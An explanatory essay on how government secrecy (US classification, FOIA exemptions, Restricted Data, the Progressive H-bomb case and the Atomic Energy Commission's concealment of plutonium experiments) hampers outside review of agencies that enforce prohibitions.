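# Government secrecy and the outside review of agencies that enforce prohibitions

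## What an outside review of an enforcement agency needs to know

Government secrecy means withholding official information from everyone the government has not authorised to see it. Outside review is the examination of a public agency by people who neither work for it nor depend on it, such as legislators, courts, researchers, journalists and the public. The two conflict when the agency's job is to enforce a prohibition. Such an agency usually holds the best evidence on how dangerous the banned activity still is and how often its own inspectors miss violations, but it may have good reasons to keep that evidence from outsiders.

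A sunset review is a scheduled examination of whether an agency or law should continue, usually backed by an expiry date. Suppose that ten years ago a legislature banned the private manufacture of a chemical that can be used as a weapon, and created an inspection agency to enforce the ban. Under the statute, both will lapse this year unless the legislature votes to renew them. A committee, helped by a few researchers, has to recommend renewal, amendment or expiry.

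The legislature wanted to lower the risk of an attack, so the committee first needs to know whether the danger persists. Someone may have developed a cheap antidote, or the groups that wanted the chemical may have broken up. If the danger does persist, the committee needs to know whether enforcement reduces it. It also needs to know how much public money enforcement uses and how much otherwise lawful work it prevents. Even if the reduction in danger justifies both, the committee needs to know whether a lesser measure, such as licences or a register of buyers, would achieve the same reduction.

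| Question | Evidence that bears on it | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the danger persist? | Intelligence on who wants the chemical; technical work on how easily they could make and use it | Intelligence services and the agency; independent scientists for part of the technical work |
| Does enforcement reduce it? | Inspections, violations found, estimates of violations missed | The agency, almost alone |
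| What does enforcement cost? | Budgets, firms' compliance spending, research and products given up | The legislature for totals, the agency for the breakdown, firms and scientists for their own losses |
| Would a lesser measure do? | Experience with licensing abroad or for similar substances, set against results under the ban | Foreign regulators and academics for the comparison, the agency for the results |

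Reviewers need to know what share of violators an agency catches, because the number caught doesn't show whether enforcement is working. Suppose the agency caught 40 illegal manufacturers in its first year and 10 in its last. If it caught half of all violators in both years, the number of violators fell from 80 to 20, which is consistent with a ban that works. But if there were 80 violators in both years, the catch rate fell from one half to one eighth and the agency is failing. An estimate of the catch rate would distinguish these cases, but no enforcer wants would-be violators to have it. Without that estimate, reviewers also can't say whether a lesser measure, such as licensing, would do as well as the ban, and nobody in the country can try licensing while the ban stands.

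### How classification works in the United States

The main instrument of American secrecy is classification. An official marks information as secret, after which only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it. The president sets the general rules. The current ones are in *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed on December 29, 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, supervises the system and publishes the order's text. According to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, the first Trump administration and the Biden administration retained the order. No replacement had surfaced by October 2026. The large exception is nuclear information, which Congress made secret by statute, under the name Restricted Data, without requiring an official to mark it first.

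Original classification is the first decision to make a piece of information secret. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority may make it, and three other conditions must also be met. The government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons of mass destruction, the vulnerabilities of systems and installations, and anything supplied by a foreign government. And the official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. Much of what the imagined agency knows about the danger would meet these conditions, but a university laboratory's study of the chemical would not if the laboratory worked without government involvement.

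Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure is expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. These terms are vague, and classifiers seem to have responded by favoring the middle level. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997), chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, reported in its chapter *Rethinking Classification* that 71 percent of classified information was Secret, 20 percent Confidential and 9 percent Top Secret. It also concluded that agencies classified more than security required. Under the present order, officials must leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about whether to classify it, though nobody has a right to sue under this rule. If the doubt is about the level, they must choose the lower one.

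Each original decision to classify information needs an end date. The default is ten years and the usual maximum is twenty-five, with exceptions for the identities of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. If a ban lasts ten years, the default alone would keep nearly all the classified evidence secret until the vote. The order also forbids officials to classify anything in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. But a document that exposes a badly run inspectorate can still be classified if its release would also damage national security.

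Most people who mark documents as classified never make the original decision to classify. They do derivative classification, which means copying, extracting or summarising information that is already classified, or following a classification guide, an agency's list of which subjects to mark and at what level. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, put the number of guides in use at more than two thousand when Obama signed the order. A derivative classifier needs no original authority but must carry the old markings forward, including the longest period of secrecy among the sources. An analyst who uses classified inspection data in a frank report on the agency's performance will therefore produce a classified report. Under the order, writers should put the secret parts in a separate addendum "whenever practicable", which helps if the findings can stand without the data. Officials may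 also classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something that meets the test for secrecy, so a table of unclassified regional totals is not automatically safe to publish.

A person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible (this is the clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information for a recognised purpose. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not give access to all Top Secret material. The agency that supplied the information can also mark it "originator control", which forbids recipients to pass it on without permission. Officials can place information they judge exceptionally vulnerable in special access programs, which have short lists of approved readers.

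### What outsiders can demand

The Freedom of Information Act gives any person a right of access to federal agency records, enforceable in court. CSOSA, the federal agency that supervises offenders in Washington, lists nine exemptions to this right and three special exclusions for law enforcement. Exemption 3 covers information that other statutes make secret. Exemption 1, on national security, and Exemption 7, on law enforcement, are the important ones for the imagined committee's researchers.

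Exemption 1 protects information that is "in fact properly classified" under the president's order, so a judge can review the classification, though not strictly. As the Department of Justice describes the case law, courts accept that any forecast of harm is partly speculative and ask whether the agency's judgement passes a test of "reasonableness, good faith, specificity, and plausibility". Agencies do sometimes lose, as in *Rosenberg v. Department of Defense* (2018), where the court accepted the claimed harm for some records and rejected it for others.

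FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 7* lists six harms that justify withholding law-enforcement records, including interference with enforcement proceedings. Exemption 7(E) bears most on a review. It protects techniques and procedures for investigations, as well as guidelines for investigations if disclosure could reasonably risk helping people evade the law. Federal appeals courts disagree on whether an agency must also show that risk for techniques. The Second and Ninth Circuits don't require it to. The D.C. Circuit has applied the risk standard to techniques, but the Department of Justice quotes it as calling the standard a "relatively low bar" that requires the agency to explain logically how release might create a risk.

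Several rulings under these exemptions bear directly on the committee's questions, including whether enforcement works and what it costs. In *Garza v. U.S. Marshals Service* (2020), the appeals court let the agency withhold information about how effective its investigative techniques were. An earlier edition of the Department of Justice guide describes *Skinner v. Department of Justice* (2010), in which the FBI withheld its own numerical ratings of how well particular techniques had worked. In *Leveto v. IRS* (2001), the tax authority did not have to reveal how much it had budgeted to investigate one person. *100Reporters v. Department of State* (2022) involved a prohibition that the department itself enforced, which barred American training or assistance for foreign security units that had committed gross violations of human rights. The court let the department withhold its procedures for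 detecting and preventing breaches.

These cases concerned particular techniques, procedures and investigations. An agency-wide estimate of missed violations is a different kind of record, though an agency could argue with some force that releasing it would help violators judge their chances of being caught. But agencies cannot ordinarily withhold techniques that the public already knows well, such as wiretaps, and one court ordered the release of a general outline of operational steps because it revealed no specific method. An outsider can reasonably hope to learn roughly what an inspectorate does, but is much less likely to learn how effective it is.

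### Who can see the evidence, and who can talk about it

These rules divide everyone who might judge the imagined agency into three groups. Agency staff see the most, subject to need-to-know limits, but their jobs and reputations are at stake. Cleared reviewers work elsewhere, perhaps for the committee or an audit office. They may see classified material but may not freely disclose it, so the public has to take their conclusions partly on trust. The uncleared public, which includes most scientists and journalists, can publish and argue without permission, but only about open records and what it can find out for itself. This group also includes the firms that the agency inspects, which know a great deal about inspections of their own premises and have an interest in the outcome.

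Under the order, anyone with authorised access, inside or outside the agency, may challenge a classification and appeal to an interagency panel made up entirely of federal officials. The panel's decisions can make more information public, but its task is to rule on classification markings.

### Shallow and deep secrets

The damage a secret does to a review depends partly on whether the reviewers know it exists. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew this distinction in 1988 for private disputes, and the legal scholar David Pozen adapted it for governments in *Deep Secrecy* (2010). Pozen calls a secret shallow if ordinary citizens know that the government is withholding relevant information from them and can estimate its content to some degree. He calls it deep if a small group of similarly placed officials conceals even its existence, so that outsiders cannot learn of it, check it or influence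 its use.

A recent American order on artificial intelligence contains a clear case of a shallow secret. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the president directed agencies in June 2026 to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The process would also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" under a voluntary oversight framework. Anyone can learn that the test exists and who runs it, and can complain that its contents are secret.

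Pozen's example of a deep secret, taken from the political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, is the US government's radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War. Calling the experiments a deep secret is debatable, because everybody knew that the government was keeping military plans secret during the war. Pozen answers that this general knowledge gave the public no effective notice of anything so unexpected. Whether a secret counts as deep depends on how specifically one describes it, and he offers no formula for choosing the description.

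He offers four measures of a secret's depth: how many people know that something is hidden, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they learn it. Timing matters most in a sunset review. If the imagined agency has a damning internal study, and the committee first hears of it a month after voting to renew the agency, the study was a deep secret for the committee's purposes. The mix of people matters too. Two auditors from another institution probably reduce depth more than fifty additional inspectors, because the auditors have different duties and less reason to protect the agency.

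When a secret is shallow, the committee can at least record the gap, ask for a cleared reviewer, or give the agency's unsupported claims less weight. A deep secret leaves no visible gap, so the review looks complete when it is not. Information law is a poor remedy because people cannot easily request what they do not know exists, as Unredacted (2010), a blog on public-records requests, points out. Even if someone correctly guesses that records exist, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny it when their existence is classified. Shallow secrets can also be harmful, and Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall, has since drawn attention to those that conceal illegal government conduct.

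### Whether the secret is justified, and whether the agency is

Arguments about secret agencies often confuse whether the government should withhold a given piece of information with whether the agency that holds it should exist. A useless agency can still hold information that should stay secret. If the imagined chemical has stopped being dangerous, the names of the agency's informants still deserve protection, and perhaps so do inspection methods that other enforcers share. Conversely, an agency that prevents real attacks may also hide the money it wastes.

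An American court dealt with something close to the first case in *New York Times v. NSA* (2016), which the Department of Justice cites. The surveillance program had already ended, but the court found that releasing records about it could still do harm, because they would reveal techniques that the agency remained authorised to use. The judge did not need to decide whether the program had been worth running, and a ruling under Exemption 1 would not normally settle that.

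The questions are not wholly independent. Some methods need protection only because an agency is still using them, and a habit of hiding mistakes is evidence about how well its managers run it. But neither connection supports the conclusion an agency would most like the committee to draw, that a threat is serious enough to justify renewing the agency because the threat assessment is properly secret. An assessment that found a small and shrinking danger could be just as properly secret if it would expose its informants.

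## Restricted Data: secrecy written into nuclear law

The president's order does not let officials classify the university laboratory's study of the imagined chemical. But the government interprets the Atomic Energy Act's rules on Restricted Data more broadly, and the Department of Energy applies them to calculations a physicist does without government involvement as well as to its own files. If a similar statute protected the chemical ban, independent scientists might need the agency's permission to tell the committee what they had worked out for themselves.

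### How Congress came to write the rule

Scientists began nuclear secrecy before the government took an interest in it. German chemists split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and within months physicists in several countries saw that a bomb might be possible. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, an émigré at Columbia University, started asking colleagues to hold back their papers. His first attempts failed, but in June 1940 American physicists set up a committee to review papers on fission before publication. One paper they held back showed that carbon could slow neutrons well in a reactor. Quist writes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of his treatise on security classification, that German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and spent the rest of the war relying on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Nobody can know what they would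 have done with the American result, but the episode is decent evidence that withholding a scientific finding can slow a weapons programme.

The missing publications also gave the Soviet Union a clue about American nuclear research. In an account included in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the historian David Holloway describes how the young Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov looked through foreign journals in early 1942 and noticed that the famous names no longer appeared. Flyorov concluded that the Americans had made the research secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

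In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill to put atomic energy under a civilian commission. His draft separated basic scientific information, which people could circulate freely, from "related technical information", which the commission could restrict. After almost four months of work, the Senate committee dropped the distinction, partly because its members could not find a workable way to draw it. They had also learned that Soviet spies were seeking atomic secrets in the United States and Canada, and the Secretary of War had told them that the Espionage Act did not stop private persons from sharing military information they had discovered themselves. In the revised bill, the section called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". President Truman signed the bill on August 1, 1946.

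In their report, the senators described the secrets as matters of science and engineering that other nations "can and will discover", and the protection as temporary.

### The definition, clause by clause

The current definition of Restricted Data comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced the 1946 Act when private industry wanted to build reactors. The definition begins with "all data concerning" and then lists three subjects.

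The first subject covered by the definition of Restricted Data is the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". Congress added "design" in 1954, and "utilization" includes how armed forces would use the weapons. The second is "the production of special nuclear material", which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium, so the definition covers enrichment plants as well as bombs. The third is the use of that material "in the production of energy", which on its face includes every nuclear power station. The 1946 definition was nearly the same but used the terms "fissionable material" and "power".

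The definition excludes only information that the responsible agency has declassified or removed from the category. It has no exception for information that a private person produced, that a foreign journal has printed, or that would do no harm if published. A new fact about uranium enrichment is therefore Restricted Data even if no official has heard of it, unless the agency has already released that area of work.

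### Born secret

Neither Act contains the phrase "born secret" or the version officials tend to use, "born classified". Both phrases describe the effect of the definition, which makes information secret because of its subject, without anyone having to make a decision or stamp a document. Quist writes that the government has the power to release Restricted Data but not to make information Restricted Data. He adds that the Act never calls the information classified, and that readers infer this from the provisions on declassification.

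The Act's text supports automatic secrecy fairly plainly. Officials also inferred from the words "all data" that Restricted Data includes what private people work out without government money or documents, but the text gives much weaker support to that claim. In 1947 the Attorney General told the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the programme, that he saw "considerable indication" that Congress meant to cover private work. But he also suggested removing any doubt by amending the Act, perhaps with the words "whatever the source or origin". Congress never made that change. For some years the doubt hardly mattered, because companies in the field worked under contracts or access agreements that bound them to secrecy anyway.

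Whether the Act covered privately developed data began to matter in 1960, when several companies wanted to develop gas centrifuges, which might enrich uranium cheaply in plants small enough to hide. The Commission drafted rules for what it later called "Private Restricted Data" and asked the Justice Department whether they were lawful. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, recounts this in a study printed with the House report. In June 1965 Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, told the Commission's lawyer, Franklin Parks, that controlling private data would have been a drastic step, one he would have expected Congress to mention where it explained its other domestic controls. In a draft letter that September, he also pointed to a section that let the Commission protect Restricted Data "received by any person" in connection with an activity authorised under the Act.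 The word "received" does not naturally describe something the person invented.

Parks conceded that the arguments in the letter had "substantial merit", but replied that Barrett had ignored the history, because the overriding public concern in 1946 was to protect the secret of the bomb. The Justice Department eventually accepted the rules on condition that the Commission delete the references to criminal penalties. The New York City Bar Association called the legal basis "fragile support" for such a limit on private rights. After several redrafts, the Commission shelved the rules in 1969 and went back to negotiating contracts under which firms accepted secrecy and neither side paid the other.

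Parks was right about the mood of 1946, which explains why Congress wanted strict controls but is little evidence of whether it had private laboratories in mind. It seems more likely that, as the bar association argued, the question had not come up because important private research began only after 1954.

The courts had little chance to settle the matter, because private parties usually did what the Commission asked. In 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine made the cuts and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped their centrifuge research at the Commission's request.

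### Restricted Data and ordinary classification compared

| Question | Ordinary classification | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is secret? | An official with classification authority, case by case | Congress, in advance and by subject |
| What triggers secrecy? | A judgement that disclosure could damage national security | The subject matter alone |
| Does it expire? | By default after ten years, and usually after twenty-five at most | No |
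| Who can release it? | The classifying agency, or an interagency panel on appeal | The Energy Department, jointly with the Defense Department for military uses of weapons |
| Does it cover private work? | Only if the government owns or controls the information | Yes, on the government's reading |
| What are the penalties? | Prosecutors rely on the Espionage Act and other statutes | The Act has its own crimes, with sentences up to life, and allows injunctions |

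Congress considered an expiry date for Restricted Data but decided against it. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told a congressional committee in 1957 that the House bill for the 1954 Act had limited the secrecy of each piece of Restricted Data to three years, unless officials made a specific finding in the last six months that the nation's security still required it. The final Act instead required the Commission to keep its secrets under continuous review, with no deadline and no consequence if it found nothing to release.

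The penalties depend heavily on state of mind. As the statute stood in 1980, a person who disclosed Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation could go to prison for life. If the person only had "reason to believe" that someone would use the data for either purpose, the maximum was ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Government employees and contractors also faced a fine of up to $2,500 for passing Restricted Data to an unauthorised person. Prosecutors did not have to prove anything about injury to the country for this charge.

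Quist raises the possibility that someone could create Restricted Data and then be forbidden to possess it because they lacked a clearance. Energy Department witnesses told Congress in 1980 that the Act does not prohibit mere possession. They also said it was a particularly complex problem to require private researchers to submit work before publication if they had never had access to Restricted Data. The House Committee on Government Operations concluded that the government could not require it. But anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material must either apply for a patent, which the department can then inspect, or report the invention to the department directly.

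### Formerly Restricted Data and the steps to release

Formerly Restricted Data is still secret, despite its name. Congress created the category in 1954, though the label came later, for information mainly about the military use of weapons rather than their design. The Energy and Defense Departments must agree that the information fits this description and that the rules for ordinary defence secrets will protect it adequately. Military personnel can then see it with a military clearance instead of the special one that Restricted Data requires, but it can still go to another country only under a formal cooperation agreement. If the two departments disagree about whether to publish it, the president decides. The Act has a similar arrangement with the head of the CIA for information about foreign nuclear programmes.

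The first official attempt to set principles for declassification came in late 1945, when General Leslie Groves, head of the wartime bomb project, asked his scientific adviser Richard Tolman to form a committee. According to Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, the committee listed eight grounds for release, including that it would advance science and that outsiders already knew the information. It listed three against: harm to military security, to the American position in international talks, and to patents. The members considered a ninth ground for release, "information that cannot be kept secret", but decided that it was not a proper criterion. They accepted that close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that it would weaken the country "disastrously" over perhaps twenty.

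The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to release Restricted Data only if publication would not "adversely affect" the nation's defence and security. Officials found it difficult to say that of any technical fact, since almost anything might help an adversary a little. In 1954 Congress adopted a looser test, "undue risk", which lets officials accept a small danger for a larger benefit.

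Under a 1998 Energy Department regulation, officials first ask whether new information falls within the definition of Restricted Data. If it does, they ask whether the department can release it immediately. They presume that information in fourteen areas is unclassified and that information in six others is classified, but they can override those presumptions under criteria in the regulation. A senior official makes the original decision to release a subject, and lower officials then apply it to individual documents. Eric Fygi, the department's deputy general counsel, told Congress in 1980 that the original decision was "highly judgmental" and could alter the status of thousands of documents. He doubted that the department could reverse it. But the 1998 regulation lets officials classify new information in a subject they have already released, if that information has not spread widely.

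Everyone involved in these decisions works for the executive branch, and most work for the department that builds the weapons. The Defense Department has a say on military uses, but it is hardly an outside reviewer.

### *United States v. The Progressive*

In 1978 the editors of *The Progressive*, a left-leaning monthly in Wisconsin with a circulation of about 40,000, asked a freelance writer named Howard Morland for an article about nuclear secrecy. Morland had served in the air force and taken a few undergraduate science courses. Over six months he pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works by reading, visiting weapons plants and museums, and questioning officials and physicists. The government never argued that he had seen classified documents. Sam Day, the managing editor, believed that the mystique of the H-bomb kept the American public out of the debate about the arms race but did nothing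 to stop a foreign government with the industry to build one.

Day sent a draft to four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, which does research for the Energy Department but does not design weapons. In their later book about the case, *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), they recall finding serious technical errors alongside some plausible ideas that were new to them. The draft gave no sizes or proportions, and they thought that a country starting from it would need a multibillion-dollar programme to produce a weapon. Most of them saw no harm in publication, though one feared that it might encourage somebody to start a weapons programme. They were not neutral witnesses, since two of them later assisted the defence, but all four thought at the time that Morland could make his point about secrecy with much less detail.

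Another copy reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT. He urged the magazine not to print the article and, when the editors refused, gave his copy to the Energy Department. The editors then sent the department their final version and asked it to check the facts. Officials answered that parts of it were Restricted Data and that cuts and rewriting would solve the problem. The editors decided to print the whole article.

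On March 9, 1979, a federal court temporarily barred publication, and on March 26 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction. American courts very rarely stop publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to do so for the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart had asked whether publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, and Justice White had stressed that Congress had not authorised such an order. In Morland's case the government argued that Congress had authorised such orders in the Atomic Energy Act. The magazine replied that the Act forbids people to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data but does not mention publishing.

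Warren held that those verbs included publishing in a magazine. In the passages that the House Committee on Government Operations reproduces, he accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might save a medium-sized country time by providing "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He compared publishing it to revealing troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had said in 1931 courts could prevent. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. If he had to risk a mistake, he preferred to limit freedom of the press somewhat rather than let people die.

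Warren's treatment of open sources matters most for outside review. The magazine argued that anyone diligent enough could find Morland's facts. The government answered that public information could become secret once someone combined it in a sufficiently revealing way. Warren found concepts in the article that he could not find in the public record, and he gave weight to Morland's skill in separating relevant facts from irrelevant ones. On this reasoning, independent analysts who do better work run a greater risk of producing a secret.

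The case ended before an appeals court ruled. On August 27 Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent members of Congress and several newspapers an 18-page letter containing substantially the same design information. On September 15 the government obtained an order to stop a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing it. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, which was not on the government's list of recipients, published the full letter. The Justice Department dropped both cases on September 17. A year later it decided against criminal charges and agreed to release about 95 percent of the secret court papers. The magazine paid its own legal costs of about $250,000.

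The lawsuit also revealed some of the information it was meant to protect. In a public affidavit, Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed that Morland had described the weapon's basic principles correctly in general terms. The Energy Department's security rules forbade its weapons experts to confirm or deny the accuracy of such articles.

Warren's opinion was never tested on appeal, so its value as a precedent is unclear. It is still unsettled whether the First Amendment allows the government to stop or punish the publication of a weapon design that a private person has worked out from open sources. Barrett doubted in 1965 that Congress had meant to cover such work, and no higher court decided that question either.

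### The 1980 House report and the rule since then

The House Committee on Government Operations investigated the affair but made no formal findings or recommendations on Restricted Data, because the newly released court papers had not reached it in time. It published a factual account instead. The report still contains considerable criticism, much of it from witnesses and from one member, the Republican congressman Paul McCloskey.

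The Energy Department told the committee that the Act had worked, because judges had enforced it in both cases and only "unfortunate factual developments" had let the material out. McCloskey asked Fygi whether the department's real weapon was the threat of using the law rather than the law itself. Fygi said this "may very well be true" but denied any deliberate policy of frightening scientists. According to McCloskey, Justice Department and FBI officials held out little hope of convicting private citizens.

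The committee also recorded that the department classified a letter from its critics. The four Argonne physicists had written to Senator John Glenn in April 1979, asking Congress to investigate the government's own release of classified information during the case. The department kept the letter classified after national publications had printed it in full, and declassified it on March 19, 1980, the day before a congressional hearing on the case. The timing looks political, but it does not prove that the letter contained no Restricted Data when the department first classified it.

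McCloskey introduced a bill to exclude lawfully published information, and anything derived from it, from the definition of Restricted Data. It would also have required prosecutors to prove that a private person specifically intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The definition Quist quotes in his later account has no exclusion for lawfully published information.

The department has since used its power over private work again, under a more formal procedure. A 1998 regulation allows only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to classify privately generated information, and requires them to do so personally and in writing. The Secretary first did this on June 26, 2001, for certain information about SILEX, a process that separates isotopes with lasers. The procedure protects private researchers from a hasty decision by a junior official, but it fits poorly with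 the doctrine that such information is secret from birth. Under that doctrine, the Secretary would only have to decide whether to release the information, not whether to classify it.

In *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), published in the FAS newsletter Secrecy News, Steven Aftergood reported that 2001 was still the latest such case and called the policy "constitutionally questionable". His account and Quist's both predate 2025, so they don't cover any rule changes in 2025 or 2026. The department can amend its regulation without a vote in Congress, so anyone relying on the procedure should check the current text of Title 10, Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

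### The defence and the objections

Defenders of the rule point out that nobody can recall a weapon design after publication. Under ordinary classification, information isn't secret until an official classifies it, and a private author may publish it before then. Government lawyers told Warren that Congress had made the data secret from its creation to give officials time to assess it. Mistaken secrecy is easier to correct, because officials can release withheld information later. In 1980, the Energy Department said that nuclear proliferation and terrorism had made the rule as necessary as it was just after the war.

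This is a good argument for protecting a secret that only a few people can work out. It is much weaker once several outsiders can work it out independently, as Hansen's letter showed. The government learned of Morland's article only because a reader handed it over and the editors asked for a fact-check, and it could not find every copy of Hansen's letter. Delay may still be worthwhile, and Warren was concerned with how fast a country could build a bomb. But he could only guess how much time the article would save, and the injunction lasted about six months.

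Critics have objected to the scope of the rule since the 1950s, when it still covered most reactor technology. Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a New York bar committee in 1953, proposed that atomic information should be "born free" unless it concerned weapons or the Commission found a positive reason to withhold it. In 1956 an expert panel recommended that Congress limit the rule to weapons. The Commission's general manager, K. E. Fields, replied that new work in any area the Commission had released was already unclassified from the start. He also warned that a narrower rule would pass some decisions to the Defense Department, which could then keep its own reactor work secret. His warning was fair, but under the system he defended, researchers could speak freely only about subjects the Commission had already opened. Kenyon complained a year later that outsiders could not tell which subjects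 those were, and so did not dare publish original ideas.

The government answered the free speech objection by arguing that Congress had judged the information dangerous and that judges should defer to Congress. It also distinguished technical data from the political history in the Pentagon Papers. That distinction makes sense for the working parts of a bomb, but it is less convincing when the technical detail is itself evidence in a political argument. Morland believed his technical detail was such evidence, because he was trying to prove that the secrecy did not work. The Argonne physicists' view that he needed less detail weakens his case for printing all of it, but it does not show that the Energy Department should decide how much he needed.

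The remaining objection is that the department judges its own secrets. The Argonne physicists warned Senator Glenn that officials who can classify and declassify selectively can steer public debate. In the department's defense, few people outside it know enough to say what a design detail would reveal, though this is partly because of the secrecy.

The Department of Energy has sometimes released a great deal of information. Hazel O'Leary, the Energy Secretary from 1993 to 1997, published a complete list of American nuclear tests, inventories of highly enriched uranium and weapons-grade plutonium, and most of the secret research on inertial confinement fusion. Aftergood, who watched the project from its periphery, concludes in Secrecy News that the choice of agency head matters more than the wording of the rules. Nobody could undo her releases, but he adds that her successors behaved more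 like her predecessors. Outsiders received those figures because O'Leary wanted to publish them, though the Act would have allowed her to keep them secret.

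## How secrecy affected scrutiny of the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission ran the American nuclear programme from January 1947 to January 1975, and for most of that time it decided what outsiders could learn about its work. This makes it a good test of whether secrecy protects an agency from outside review. Its records are also unusually open, because Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary's disclosures in late 1993 led President Clinton to appoint a committee to search them. The committee found that officials had repeatedly used secrecy to avoid criticism. Even so, Congress had abolished the Commission almost twenty years before the committee began its search.

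### What the Commission enforced

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 banned private ownership of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. It also barred companies from using nuclear technology commercially. The five commissioners enforced these prohibitions and also ran the weapons programme.

Congress relaxed the ban in 1954 and let companies build and operate reactors under licence, although the government kept ownership of the fuel until Congress changed the law again in 1964. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) traces the 1954 decision mainly to worries about American leadership and prestige, since Britain and the Soviet Union were both working on civilian nuclear power. Companies had also complained at public hearings in 1953 that they could make no progress without access to secret data. Legislators therefore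 loosened the ban largely on evidence of its drawbacks, which firms and foreign competitors supplied, so they didn't need the Commission's files. Whether private ownership had become any less dangerous seems to have played little part in the debate.

The 1954 Act left the Commission responsible for making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock, who wrote as official historians of a successor agency, conclude that a single agency could not do all three well and that the Commission put regulation last. Willard Libby, a chemist who served as a commissioner, worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The Commission therefore had reasons to hide bad news about radiation even when the news would have been of no use to a foreign government.

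### The radiation experiments

By April 1947, doctors working for the bomb programme had injected plutonium into seventeen hospital patients to learn how the body retains and excretes it. Most of what outsiders know about why the Commission hid the injections comes from the *ACHRE Report* (1995), by President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments.

In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, who had been deputy medical director of the wartime project, recommended releasing a report on two of the patients. He thought the declassification guide already allowed everything in it. According to *The AEC's Reaction*, part of the report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a Commission declassification officer refused on February 28, 1947. The officer feared that the "coldly scientific manner" of the patient report would disturb the public and that the government faced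 "a devastating lawsuit" unless someone had documented the patients' consent. That July the heads of the biology and health divisions at Argonne National Laboratory advised that release would not harm the national interest, but the Commission refused again on the ground that the doctors had not given the plutonium as treatment.

A memorandum of April 17, 1947, made this reasoning a general instruction. Colonel O. G. Haywood wrote to H. A. Fidler, a Commission official who handled declassification, that no document should be released if it referred to human experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and that officials should classify such documents as Secret. *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (Deseret News, December 1994) was among the press reports that published these words that month. Until at least April 1949, public relations and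 insurance staff reviewed medical research reports before the Commission released them. The notes of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments record a 1948 case in which the insurance branch considered whether a paper "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees. The branch decided that it could not predict any unjustified harm to the Commission.

The Commission's own ethical rules gave it another reason for secrecy. In two letters in 1947, its general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that experiments offer the patient some hope of benefit and that doctors obtain and record the patient's consent. The Commission then declassified only the experiments that met these requirements. None of the seventeen injections did, so they stayed secret. Scientists wrote a fuller report on the injections in 1950. Its data became the basis for widely used plutonium safety procedures,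 but the public could not obtain the report until 1971.

The advisory committee accepted that some secrecy was justified, since parts of the research touched on the design and testing of weapons, and it never estimated what share was unjustified. It found that officials withheld the plutonium reports because of concerns about publicity and legal liability, evidently without a direct security reason. In some other cases, it found clearer documentation of a public relations motive than of a security motive.

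The rules of the time partly explain this. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that classification guidelines in the late 1940s told officials to protect the government's "prestige" as well as national security. The committee also acknowledged that some officials may have thought hostile public opinion itself endangered security. They could have held that view sincerely, because they believed the country's safety depended on the weapons programme and the programme depended on public support. But that view makes almost any damaging fact about the programme a security matter, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials withheld it to protect security or prestige. A 1951 presidential order limited classification to national security, but officials reportedly still cited bad publicity as a reason to withhold details of the injections in the early 1970s.

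Formal classification also mattered less than these episodes suggest. After about 1950 officials rarely classified the existence of human radiation research, and in 1955 the Commission's medical advisers said that less than 5 percent of its medical programme was classified. Officials also kept research quiet by telling researchers that a subject was unclassified but should be kept from the press, and by assuring members of the public that the Commission did no experiments on people. The advisory committee struggled to explain these denials, because another division of the Commission was advertising the success of such research.

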